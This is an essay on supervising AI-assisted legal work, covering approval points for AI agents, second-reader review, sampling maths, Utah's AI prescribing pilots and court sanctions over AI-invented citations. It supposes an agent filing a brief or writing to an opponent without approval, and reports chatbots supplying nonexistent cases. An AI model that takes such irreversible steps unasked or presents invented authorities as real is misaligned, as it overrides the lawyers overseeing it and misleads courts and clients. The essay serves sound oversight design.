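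In technology-assisted review, software does most of the sorting. Lawyers who know the case mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from their decisions and ranks the rest. The lawyers correct its results over several rounds. When few new relevant documents are turning up, they stop and read a random sample of the documents the software set aside to estimate recall, the share of all relevant documents that the process found.

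Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack (2011) compared technology-assisted review with human review, using results from the TREC Legal Track, a series of public tests. The technology-assisted methods found about 77% of the relevant documents on average, while the human reviewers found about 59% and selected many more irrelevant ones. Cormack had worked on one of the successful systems, so he was not neutral. In 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal judge in New York, approved technology-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a case with about three million emails. The English High Court approved it in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* in 2016.

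Lawyers using this method spend their time at the beginning, teaching the software what counts as relevant, and at the end, testing what it rejected. This is much closer to proportionate oversight than to checking everything. Courts could accept it partly because the rules on handing over documents require a reasonable search, not a perfect one.

The method suits document review because the documents form a fixed collection, a lawyer can mark each one as relevant or not, and there are usually enough relevant ones for a sample to be informative. These conditions don't hold for a whole brief, because nobody can take a random sample of the arguments it might have included. Recall also counts every relevant document equally, so a process that finds 80% of them can still miss the manager's email about later deliveries. Lawyers still need to look separately for the few documents that could decide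 the case, for example by asking the manager what he wrote.

### Approval points when an agent does the whole job

An AI agent can carry a brief through all five stages in a single run. If it misunderstands the question, it will find the wrong cases, build an argument on them and polish the result before anyone has seen a page. The partner may then have only one afternoon to review the brief before the deadline. Even if the partner notices the mistake, there may only be time to patch the brief. If the agent has already sent the supplier's lawyers a message that reveals a weakness in the claim, the partner can't undo the disclosure by reviewing the work later.

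The SRA now expects supervisors to oversee live work at key stages "where appropriate", rather than "at all key stages". It accepts that for advice and transactions, the only key stage may be the delivery of the final product. In more complex work, supervisors should see enough of how a case is progressing to oversee it effectively. When they delegate tasks to unauthorised people, they should also establish when and how they will check the work, so that they can deal with problems early.

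The guidance is easiest to apply to work that lasts long enough for a supervisor to check on it. A trainee may spend three days on a brief, which gives the partner time to ask how it is going. An agent may finish in ten minutes, so a firm that wants to oversee it at key stages has to make it stop at them. The SRA recognised the problem of speed in an early report on AI, where it said that supervision should be able to "cope with the increased speed", according to Legal Futures.

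Checking only the final product is also riskier when the advice was written by AI than when a colleague wrote it. A trainee who drafts a letter about the $300,000 offer has probably discussed the case with the partner along the way, and the discussion may reveal that she has misunderstood it. A partner who sees only an agent's finished letter has had no such discussion. The revised guidance might still permit this, but the partner would have little chance of catching a mistake in how the agent framed the case.

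For the brief in the contract case, four approval points would cover most of the danger:

- **Before the search.** The agent states the question it will answer and how it plans to research it, and the partner compares this with the supplier's motion.
- **Before drafting.** It lists the cases and documents it will use, those it considered and rejected, and the searches it ran. The associate then looks for what is missing.
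- **After verification.** The associate has checked the citations, and the partner reviews the argument. If the agent changes the text after that, the approval no longer covers the changed passages.
- **Before filing.** A named lawyer checks the final version and its attachments, and files it.

Stopping for approval before filing matters most, because filing is hard to undo. An agent should also stop before other irreversible acts, such as writing to an opponent. A written instruction to ask first is weak protection because an agent may misread it, so it is safer not to give the agent the password to the court's filing system.

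Making an agent ask before every search, edit and file it opens would leave a reviewer little time for each request. A cautious firm might still do this, and California's guidance, which links oversight to autonomy, could seem to encourage it. Suppose the agent asks for approval 60 times per brief, and a partner has eight hours a week for eight briefs. The partner would receive 480 requests and have one minute for each. With four approval points per brief, the partner would receive 32 requests and have 15 minutes for each, even without delegating any.

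Direct evidence on how lawyers respond to frequent approval requests is lacking, but hospitals have had a similar problem for decades. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of the overrides were justified because the alerts were trivial. But someone who has correctly dismissed fifty unimportant warnings is likely to dismiss the next one quickly, even if it is serious.

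Cognitive forcing might make the remaining approvals more thoughtful. Before showing the agent's version of the question, the software could prompt the partner to write one sentence on what the motion is about. This would take a minute and give the partner something to compare with the agent's version. It would also be annoying, and *To Trust or to Think* suggests that people may dislike the designs that help them most. A firm should therefore probably use it only where a mistake would spread through all the later work.

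A firm can also test its approval points by inserting a few research plans that contain deliberate mistakes. If the lawyers catch the mistakes, and the agent almost never makes them in real work, the firm can stop requiring approval for research plans and give the time to an approval point where lawyers often find something to change.

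## What does review by a senior colleague add?

The partner in the contract case reviews a brief that the associate has already checked. This review takes several hours of the firm's most expensive time, so the partner needs to catch mistakes that the associate missed. How many the partner catches depends partly on skill and partly on how much the partner relies on the associate.

### How many errors two readers leave

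Suppose a year's AI-assisted briefs contain 100 errors and the associate catches 70. A careful partner might catch 18 of the remaining 30, so 12 would reach the court. A partner who trusts the associate and skims the drafts might catch only six, so 24 would reach the court. In both cases, the files would show that a partner had reviewed the briefs.

The figure of 12 assumes the two reviews are independent, meaning the partner is as likely to catch an error the associate missed as one the associate caught. Reading separately does not guarantee this, because people with similar training tend to miss similar things. Suppose 60 of the errors concern sources, such as a misquoted ruling, and 40 concern judgment, such as an argument that concedes something the client needs at trial. The associate catches 90% of the source errors but only 40% of the judgment errors, or 70 in all. The table compares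 two possible second readers: another associate with exactly the same strengths, and a partner who catches 80% of judgment errors but only 20% of source errors.

| Who reads after the associate | Source errors left | Judgment errors left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Another associate with the same strengths | 0.6 | 14.4 | 15 |
| The partner | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.6 |

If the partner had read the briefs first, they would have caught only 44 of the 100 errors, far fewer than either associate. The partner is still the better choice for the second review, because most of the errors the associate missed are the kind a partner notices. This is the best argument for a *senior* second reader. It also suggests that partners shouldn't spend their review rechecking page numbers unless a court requires it.

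Reviewers can also make each other less careful. Suppose a draft has 100 errors. If the associate catches only half of them because she expects the partner to look, and the partner catches only a fifth of the rest because the associate has already looked, 40 errors remain, compared with 30 if one careful associate had worked alone.

A firm that adopts AI can lose an independent reviewer without deciding to. When a trainee wrote the first draft, the associate who reviewed it had no part in writing it. If the associate now prompts the AI system herself, she is reviewing a draft whose approach she chose, and the partner is the first independent reader.

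### What happens when people check each other's work

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on second readers. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2018) examined a year of results for 805,206 women in England. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and the screening centre sent disagreements to arbitration. The second radiologist alone spotted 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers found by screening. That is one extra cancer for every 1,284 second readings, though some were at such an early stage that they might never have caused harm.

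The process also removed false alarms. The first radiologists wanted to call back 4.8% of the women for more tests, but after arbitration the centres called back 4.1%. Similarly, a partner can restore a good argument that an associate has cut.

It seems to help if the second reader does not know what the first one decided. *Blinded Double Reading Yields a Higher Programme Sensitivity than Non-Blinded Double Reading* (Klompenhouwer et al., 2015) compared the two arrangements in the Netherlands. Screening caught a larger share of cancers when the second reader worked blind, but it also called back more healthy women.

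Everyday checks in hospitals are often much less independent. For *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses of medicine to children in an Australian hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses. In 92.5% of those cases, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the check, such as her own calculation of the dose. Only 36 of the checks were fully independent. The researchers found no clear link between the required checks and fewer errors.

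Errors were less likely, however, when nurses chose to double-check a dose that the policy did not cover. They may have paid more attention to a check they had decided to make themselves. This was not a randomised trial, so the difference could also arise because more careful nurses did more of the voluntary checks. But an associate who hands over a brief and says the citations are all fine influences the partner in much the same way as the nurses influenced one another.

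Senior review can fail in auditing too. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American public companies, describes an audit team that did not properly test a client's controls over a business combination. The audit firm traced the failure partly to weak review by a partner, who appeared to rely heavily on a senior manager even though the manager was new to the team.

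A second reviewer may also see only some of the work. In a Utah pilot that began in 2025, an AI system from Doctronic recommends whether to renew a patient's prescription. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew over the first five months. If the first physician did not approve a renewal and asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. Overall, at least one physician thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, so the second physicians approved about two-thirds of the renewals that the first had held up. But they could not catch a dangerous renewal that the first physician had wrongly approved, because they did not see those cases. Similarly, a partner who reads only the passages an associate has marked as doubtful will miss any errors in the rest.

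Firms can make a partner's review more independent with little extra effort. The partner can read the supplier's motion before the draft, and the associate's comments last. The associate can give the partner a list of what she has *not* checked, so that the partner sees the gaps instead of being reassured.

### How large a sample has to be

Partners who supervise a lot of routine work usually read only a sample of it. If a share *p* of the documents contain an error and the supervisor picks *n* of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad document is

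1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 2% of a junior's documents are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the supervisor has to read 149 documents.

This assumes that the supervisor picks at random from a large number of documents and recognises any error on seeing it. A supervisor who notices only 60% of errors has about a 45% chance of finding one among 50 documents, and needs to read 249 for a 95% chance. Skimming more documents can therefore be less effective than reading fewer carefully. A supervisor who skims 149 documents and notices 60% of the errors has an 83% chance of finding one, compared with 87% for a supervisor who reads 100 carefully and notices every error.

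A sample is not random if the junior chooses it, even honestly. Suppose a trainee finishes 100 AI-assisted letters and shows the partner the 20 that worry her. Those 20 may well contain more mistakes than average, but the mistakes that do not worry her, including those that AI has written up smoothly, are in the other 80. A partner who reads only the letters she chooses will never see those mistakes, however many letters she brings. This is a good reason for the SRA's rule that a small sample should include work the junior did not ask the supervisor to look at.

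In one of the SRA's invented cases, a consumer claims firm fixed its supervision by having supervisors review several randomly chosen live files from each case handler every month. Choosing files from every handler ensures that nobody's work escapes review by chance. Reviewing live files rather than closed ones also gives the firm a chance to correct a mistake before it harms the client.

### How many people one supervisor can oversee

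The SRA thinks a solicitor with a full caseload cannot supervise ten paralegals effectively by looking at their work every few months.

Suppose a solicitor supervises ten paralegals who each complete 40 documents a month, and once a quarter the solicitor reads three documents from each of them. One paralegal gets a tenth of her documents wrong, so she has sent out about 12 bad documents by the first review. The three that the solicitor reads have only a 27% chance of including one of her mistakes, so the solicitor will probably notice nothing for another three months.

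For a 95% chance of finding one of a paralegal's mistakes, the solicitor would have to read 29 documents from each paralegal. At 15 minutes per document, that takes about 72 hours a quarter, or nearly two working weeks. It would be better to spread the reading out by checking ten documents a month from each paralegal, which would take about the same time each quarter and have a 65% chance of finding a mistake in the first month.

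AI makes this harder. If each paralegal uses it to complete 200 documents a month instead of 40, the solicitor doesn't need a larger sample to detect a 10% error rate, because detection depends on how many documents the solicitor reads, not on how many the paralegal completes. But the careless paralegal now sends out 60 bad documents a quarter instead of 12. To limit the damage to what it was before, the solicitor would have to read ten of every 40 documents instead of ten a month. For ten paralegals, that is 500 documents and 125 hours a month, which leaves little time for a caseload.

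The SRA does not limit how many people one supervisor can oversee. After the SRA investigated, the consumer claims firm hired three more full-time lawyers to supervise its 12 paralegals, or one new lawyer for every four paralegals. A firm whose paralegals use AI heavily might need more.

Sampling is poorly suited to high-risk work, however many supervisors a firm has. Suppose the firm in the SRA's example, where junior staff do high-risk work, has 1,000 files and 20 of them (2%) contain a serious mistake. A random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one of those 20. But on average it will include only one, so the other 19 clients, one of whom may be facing deportation, get no protection from the review.

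The sample is also too small to show how each area is doing. A supervisor would have to read 105 of the 200 immigration files for a 95% chance of finding a bad one. (The figure of 149 applies to very large collections.) Meeting the same standard in all five areas would mean reading 525 files, more than half of the total. For high-risk work, the SRA suggests instead that a supervisor might need "some awareness of every file". That could mean a ten-minute conversation about each case. These conversations would take 167 hours for 1,000 files, but might reveal a misunderstanding that isn't apparent from the documents.

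### How doctors and auditors adjust supervision

Hospitals reduce their supervision of a trainee doctor as the trainee becomes competent at each task. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits specialist training in the United States, recognises three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, a senior doctor is in the room or watching by video. Under indirect supervision, the senior doctor is elsewhere but immediately available. The lightest level is called oversight, a narrower use of the word than is usual in this field, and means that the senior doctor reviews the work afterwards and gives feedback. First-year trainees start under direct supervision. A trainee may be ready to treat pneumonia while the supervisor is elsewhere but still need someone beside her the first time she inserts a chest drain.

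Closer supervision does not always measurably reduce errors. *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety, and Resident Education* (Finn and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial with 22 senior doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital. For part of the trial, the senior doctors joined the trainees' daily rounds of patients already in the hospital. For the rest, they were available but did not join the rounds. The trainees' teams made 91 errors per 1,000 patient-days with the senior doctor present and 108 without, a gap that chance could easily explain. The most junior doctors also spoke less when the senior doctor was there.

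The trial suggests that adding more supervision to a team that already has some may achieve less than people expect. It does not show that supervision is useless, because all the trainees had a senior doctor to consult throughout. If a partner's presence makes a trainee less willing to describe her doubts, the firm also loses a good source of warnings.

Auditors have a more formal system. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, the American standard on supervising audits, the amount of supervision depends on:

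- the size and complexity of the company
- the work that each team member does
- the risk of a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to investors
- each team member's knowledge, skill and ability.

The partner in charge of an audit may have others supervise parts of it. But before the firm releases its report, the partner must personally review enough of the file to determine that the significant judgments were appropriate and that the evidence supports the audit opinion. A law partner could divide up a brief in a similar way, leaving routine facts to the associate and reading everything the outcome depends on.

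In a public company's audit, a reviewer from outside the team also examines the main judgments, and the firm cannot issue its report until that reviewer agrees. Someone who recently led the same company's audit normally cannot be the reviewer. Most law firms have no equivalent for briefs, although the SRA suggests a quality reviewer as good practice for high-risk or complex work. A lawyer who has not spent six months arguing the company's side may be better than the partner at noticing that the claim is weak.

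The PCAOB also has a useful rule for audits with several layers of review. When one outside audit firm supervises another, the lead auditor should consider the supervising firm's review when deciding how much to review again, but must also evaluate how well that firm supervised.

In the contract case, the partner could test the associate's cite-checking by opening five of the thirty cases at random. If the associate had ticked off ten cases without reading them, the partner would have an 89% chance of picking at least one of them. If she had skipped only one, the chance would be 17%. This fifty-minute check is therefore a good way to test whether the associate usually checks cases properly, but a poor way to find a single bad citation. It also would not satisfy a court that expects the partner to verify every citation personally.

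### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system run by Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne and gradually receives less review, much like a trainee doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued, reviews prescriptions for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a set of approved creams and gels.

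If the physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of thumb for error-free samples. No errors in 500 cases would lower that limit to about 0.6%, which could still mean up to 60 wrong prescriptions if the service treated 10,000 patients. That error rate may be tolerable for a skin cream, which a patient can stop using the next day, but it would not be for court filings, where review after the fact would come too late.

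A perfect record of agreement would be slightly suspicious, however. According to Nolla, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). If the rate were exactly 96%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row would be under 2%. If the physicians approved all 100, they might have stopped looking closely, or the system might have improved. Some disagreement is harmless, since two good dermatologists may prefer different creams.

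The state's own description of its pilots differs from the press accounts and is stricter in some ways. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. The company can apply to move to weekly reviews after the fact only if physicians have agreed with the system at least 95% of the time, with no missed "hard stops", over hundreds of cases. In the last stage, physicians review at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The office's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), binds the company to the safety protocol in its own proposal, so that protocol should settle which account is right.

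With an agreement threshold, the company gets lighter review only if physicians agree with enough of the system's prescriptions, rather than automatically after a set number of patients. But the number of cases still matters. If physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the system would meet the 95% threshold, but the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%.

Rare dangers need a different kind of test. A hard stop is a rule that blocks a prescription or refers the patient to a physician, for example because the patient is pregnant. If one applicant in 50 is pregnant, only about ten of the first 500 will test that rule. A system that handled all ten correctly could still miss about a quarter of pregnant patients. The better test is to give the system hundreds of invented patients who should trigger the rule. Utah plans to have outside auditors stress-test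 the system's safeguards.

Utah's prescription renewal pilot illustrates a related mistake. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the Doctronic system can renew 192 drugs, and that physicians would review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. That averages little more than one real-time review per drug. The state has since changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before the system can issue that group without prior approval. Physicians will then review a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Likewise, a law firm that has read 250 good AI-written letters should check how many were of the type it wants to stop reading.

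The state can also tighten supervision again. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then goes back to full physician review. Firms that relax their checks on an AI tool could similarly go back to approving every document after one serious mistake, until someone finds the cause.

The reviewers' independence is less certain. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is also one of the physicians who oversee the pilot, and a company's own adviser may find it hard to delay its product. Under the agreement, the company is "fully responsible" for monitoring. The state audits participants and has outside organisations examine their decision logs, which should help. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that the state's medical board has raised concerns about the supervision of Utah's prescribing pilots.

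### Lawyers who have no senior colleague

A lawyer who practises alone has no partner to review a brief. The SRA therefore exempts freelancers and sole practitioners without staff from its general expectation that firms arrange a supervisor, but these lawyers still have to get the work right.

Sole practitioners can check sources without help. Errors of judgment are harder to catch alone, because a lawyer who has misread a notice clause will probably misread it again the next morning. Waiting a day before rereading a draft still helps, but mostly to catch slips.

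The closest substitute for a partner is an outside lawyer. The SRA allows someone outside the firm to supervise, as long as both sides understand the arrangement, which should preferably be written down. The agreement might also cover how the supervision affects professional indemnity insurance, which pays clients' claims for bad advice.

Whether outside review is worth the cost depends mostly on how much is at stake. Suppose a sole practitioner is advising a client on a $300,000 settlement offer, there is a 5% chance that the advice contains a mistake that would cost the client $100,000, and a specialist would catch half of such mistakes. The review is then worth $2,500 on average, more than the $800 the specialist would charge for two hours at $400 an hour. If the mistake would cost the client only $2,000, the review is worth $50, far less than the specialist's fee.

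For smaller cases, two sole practitioners could review each other's work. They would have to check for conflicts of interest and get their clients' consent to share confidential documents. Each should pick files at random from the other's list, because a lawyer who chooses which files her colleague sees will leave out those with mistakes she hasn't noticed. If a client refuses consent, American lawyers can still discuss the case as a hypothetical, as long as the listener can't work out who the client is. A colleague may spot a bad argument this way, but won't find evidence like the manager's email without seeing the files.

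AI can also act as a second reader. It may miss the same problems as the system that wrote the draft, so a large firm has good reason not to replace the partner with it. A sole practitioner has no partner to review her work, so even an imperfect second reader could help. She would get more from it by asking it for the strongest arguments on each side before showing it her draft.

Sometimes a lawyer who has no senior colleague to review her work should turn it down. The SRA expects solicitors to recognise when work is beyond them and when they need expert advice. AI makes this harder for a lawyer working alone. A contract lawyer writing a letter about inheritance tax from scratch would soon discover how little she knew, but AI can give her a convincing draft in a minute. In a larger firm, a colleague might have asked why she was writing it.

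## Who answers when an AI error passes through several hands?

If several lawyers work on a brief and none opens the cited cases, a court may have to divide the blame among the person who used the AI, the colleagues who passed the text on, the lawyers who signed it and the firms that employ them.

Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules is the usual starting point in American federal courts. Lawyers must make a reasonable inquiry into the law before they sign a court paper, and their firm is jointly responsible for any violation except in exceptional circumstances. Several people can therefore be responsible for the same false citation, but judges have punished them very differently.

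### Relying on another firm

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), two firms represented a woman suing her insurer. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to write an outline for a ten-page brief and emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning AI. An associate there turned the outline into a draft. He verified the cases he had found himself but not those in the outline, because he had once worked at Ellis George and assumed someone there had already checked them. A colleague at K&L Gates commented on the draft without checking the citations either. Ellis George had agreed to finalise and file the brief, and the colleague "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that this would include a proper check.

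About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, a retired judge appointed by the court to handle an evidence dispute, found the brief persuasive and looked up the cases to learn more. When he asked about two he could not confirm, the lawyers fixed those and resubmitted the brief the same day with about half a dozen other errors still in it. Nobody told him that AI had been used until he demanded a fuller explanation.

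Wilner struck out the brief, refused the client's requests for evidence and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them. He called the episode "a collective debacle" but did not penalise any individual lawyer, because he accepted their apologies as sincere. The client, who was not at fault, paid nothing but lost the motion.

Neither firm needed to repeat all of the other's work to prevent this. If someone at K&L Gates had checked three of the 27 citations at random, which might have taken half an hour, they would have had a 72% chance of picking at least one of the nine faulty ones. Wilner also wrote that sending the outline without disclosing its origin had put the other lawyers "in harm's way". A warning would probably have made them more careful, but he still blamed them for checking nothing.

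The problem also arises when out-of-state lawyers need a local lawyer to sign and file their papers. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a federal case in Kansas, five lawyers signed two briefs that contained false citations. One of them, a Texas patent lawyer with more than thirty years' experience, had asked ChatGPT to play a judge and write an order in his client's favour. He used the cases it supplied without checking them and did not tell his colleagues. Judge Julie Robinson fined him $5,000 and withdrew his permission to appear in her court.

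The local lawyer in Kansas received the drafts on the day they were due. He read them in full but did not look up the citations, and Robinson fined him $1,000. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient to the local lawyer in a similar case. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities, but that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

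Late delivery should not be much of an excuse for a local lawyer who signs a brief without checking its citations. If it were, out-of-state firms could protect their local lawyers by sending every draft an hour before the deadline. A local lawyer who needs five hours to verify thirty citations can insist on having the brief the day before, or refuse to sign it.

### When a junior relies on a supervisor

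In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, the large law firm Butler Snow was defending the former head of Alabama's prisons. A lawyer at the firm drafted two motions and sent them to the two partners above him. One of the partners added citations from ChatGPT, five of which were false. The drafter corrected the grammar, signed the motions and filed them. He told the court that he did not typically check citations his supervisors had added.

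Judge Anna Manasco punished the drafter and the partner equally. She reprimanded them publicly, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also made them send her order to their clients, the opposing lawyers and the judge in every other case they were working on. The drafter had not known about the AI, but Manasco held that he had to check whatever he signed and that even a spot check would have exposed the problem.

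Robinson treated a junior associate in the Kansas case more gently. He had drafted other parts of one brief, but on the brief with most of the errors he only added exhibit numbers and corrected small slips. Nobody expected him to question the research of a much more experienced lawyer from outside his firm. She found that he had broken Rule 11 by signing without checking, but that his superiors had put him in "an untenable position". She admonished him publicly but did not fine him.

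Under both rulings, a supervisor's instructions do not excuse a junior lawyer who signs a false citation. The instructions may affect the punishment, especially if the junior had little say in the work. The Alabama drafter had much more control, since he wrote and filed both motions himself. The professional rule for subordinate lawyers would probably not have helped either lawyer, because whether a case exists is not an arguable question.

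A junior who did not take part in the work has a better defence. Manasco released an associate who had received the drafts by email but had not worked on them. His name was on one of the motions, but nothing suggested that he had allowed anyone to use it. She also released a lawyer whose name the drafter had added by mistake. Butler Snow had no policy on whose names should appear on a filing.

Suppose the partner in the contract case adds three cases to the brief the night before the deadline. The associate needs about half an hour to open them, but she may worry that checking will look like an accusation. A firm can spare her that worry by requiring whoever files a document to check every late addition, regardless of who made it. Butler Snow's general counsel told Manasco that the firm needed to make this clear to its junior lawyers. Late additions should also be easy to see. The partner's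 changes were marked in one of the Alabama motions but arrived as plain text in the other.

### When a supervisor relies on a junior

The head of the Alabama practice group, the other partner above the drafter, had even less to do with the citations. He left one of the two motions unread. He scanned the other, looking mainly at the facts and the headings, and approved it within about fifteen minutes. He trusted the partner who had added the cases and the drafter who had put them into the final version.

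He received the same penalties as they did. His name was on both motions, and he was the lawyer mainly responsible for the firm's work for the prisons department. Manasco criticised him for neither verifying the citations nor asking anyone else to, and said he did not normally ask his team to check citations. He had also asked to be excused from the hearing before finding out how serious the problem was.

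Even a supervisor who asks someone to check the work can be at fault. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger used AI to revise a brief and left the citations to others. After the other side reported invented quotations, he attributed the mistake to a paralegal's review. Will (2026) held that a lawyer cannot meet the duty to the court by relying on a paralegal, let alone on an AI program.

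Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that a junior lawyer had also worked on the citation check, and that the lawyer who signed did not recheck the citations afterwards. Will ordered him to pay $2,500.

Blaming a subordinate is unlikely to help. Restrepo and colleagues mention a senior lawyer in Massachusetts who tried to blame interns for fictitious citations. They describe the case as a failure of supervision.

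These rulings do not forbid all reliance on a junior. Rule 11 requires a *reasonable* inquiry, and Robinson criticized "blind reliance on another attorney". If the partner in the contract case knows which cases the associate has read and opens the most important ones and a few others at random, the reliance is not blind. Whether it is enough will depend on the court, and it may not satisfy California's new rule on personal verification.

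An associate's assurance that "the citations are fine" is hard to test. The associate could instead record, for each citation, the page that supports it, who read that page and which version of the brief they were checking. The partner could then test a few entries in minutes and see whether anyone had checked the citations added later.

### How barristers and solicitors divide the work

In England, two professions may handle the same court document. A solicitor usually deals with the client and runs the case, while a barrister, often self-employed, drafts the legal arguments and presents them in court. A solicitor may hire a barrister because the barrister knows more about the subject.

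The leading ruling on AI is the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), in which two judges dealt with two cases under the court's power to enforce lawyers' duties to it. In *Ayinde*, a homeless man challenged a council's decision about his housing. A law centre instructed a very junior barrister, whose written argument cited five cases that did not exist. *The insider* (Regan, 2025) notes that there was no accepted explanation of where they had come from. The barrister denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either deliberately included false cases or used AI.

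The law centre told the court that it relied heavily on specialist barristers and did not normally check their citations. When the council's lawyers reported that they could not find the cases, the law centre treated the matter as minor instead of investigating. An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. The two judges then referred the barrister and the solicitor to their regulators.

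They could also have started contempt proceedings against the barrister, which can lead to prison. They decided not to, partly because she was so junior and questions remained about how others had trained and supervised her.

In *Al-Haroun*, a claim for about £89 million against a bank, the client used AI for legal research and his solicitor relied on the results without checking them. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on a client for the accuracy of legal research. They referred the solicitor to the SRA but did not begin contempt proceedings, because he had not known the cases were false.

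An American lawyer who made a similar mistake avoided any penalty. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, passed on cases that Google's AI had invented. Cohen's lawyer filed them, wrongly believing they came from another lawyer, who then told the court she could not verify them. The judge called the mistake embarrassing but did not find the bad faith required for a penalty.

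English solicitors may still rely on barristers to some extent. In *Ridehalgh v Horsefield* (1994), the Court of Appeal said that a solicitor must think about a barrister's advice, but that accepting it is more reasonable if the subject is specialised. A solicitor may not know enough to disagree with a barrister about how a court will interpret an obscure statute. Relying on the barrister makes much less sense when the question is whether a case exists, because the solicitor can easily look that up.

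It would be sensible for the barrister to confirm that each case supports the argument, and for the solicitor to confirm before filing that each case exists. At one minute per case, the solicitor could check that thirty cases exist in half an hour, whereas verifying them properly would take five hours. The solicitor might still miss a real case that does not support the argument, but would catch the kind of mistake made in *Ayinde*. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, published its first formal guidance on AI in May 2026. In *Bar AI Guidance Shifts Verification Duty Focus To Law Firms*, Rich (2026) interprets the guidance as placing more of the focus for verification on solicitors' firms.

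The *Ayinde* judges also said that managing partners of law firms and heads of chambers, the groups of barristers that share offices and staff, must take practical and effective measures to ensure that lawyers understand their duties when they use AI. In similar cases in future, the court may ask whether they have done so. A managing partner can make following these measures a condition of employment, but a head of chambers has less power over established barristers because they work for themselves. Chambers do, however, train new barristers and help decide which of them get work.

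The SRA's code already makes a firm's managers responsible for its compliance with the rules. The SRA also points out in its August notice that every firm's compliance officer must take all reasonable steps to ensure the firm follows those rules, including the ones on supervision.

### What protects a firm

K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using specialist AI tools until they had completed training, and neither of its lawyers on the *Lacey* brief had access. The Texas firm that employed three of the lawyers in the Kansas case banned AI altogether. Neither policy prevented the errors, because in each case the false citations came from a lawyer outside the firm. Robinson fined the Texas firm's managing partner $3,000 for letting his name go on briefs he had not read. She also ordered him to introduce procedures to ensure that citations are accurate, because a ban without training, enforcement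 or verification would not prevent a repeat.

Butler Snow had done more. In June 2023 it had warned all its lawyers about false AI output, and it required them to get written permission before using general AI tools for research and to check the results by traditional methods. After the false citations came to light, it paid another firm to examine more than 2,400 citations in 330 earlier filings. Twenty-eight lawyers worked on the review and found no other fabrications. Manasco released Butler Snow without a penalty because she thought it had acted reasonably.

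Butler Snow also benefited from a gap in the rules. Rule 11 does not apply to motions about the exchange of evidence, so Manasco had to use the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers. To discipline the firm under that power, she had to find bad faith or its equivalent in the firm's own conduct. Under Rule 11, the firm would have been jointly responsible unless the circumstances were exceptional.

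*Leiske* is therefore a better test of whether a good policy protects a firm, because Delaware's version of Rule 11 did apply. Brinsa reports that Richards, Layton & Finger required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics. Will accepted these safeguards as exceptional circumstances and did not penalise the firm.

Brinsa also reports that the lawyer who signed the brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool he used. In July 2026, Will sent a letter ordering him and the firm to explain themselves. The letter does not mention the subcommittee, so Brinsa is the only source for that detail. If it is true, the lawyer was probably among the people at the firm who knew most about the risk.

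A policy that protects the firm can make things worse for the individual lawyer. Manasco thought the partner's use of ChatGPT especially serious because his firm had warned him so often. This seems fair to the partner, since he admitted breaking the policy. But it also gives firms a reason to write warnings they do not enforce, which would leave their lawyers to take the blame. A judge could discourage this by asking how often the firm had checked whether anyone followed the policy.

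### What increased or reduced the blame

| Case | Who used the AI | Who was penalised | Who was spared |
|---|---|---|---|
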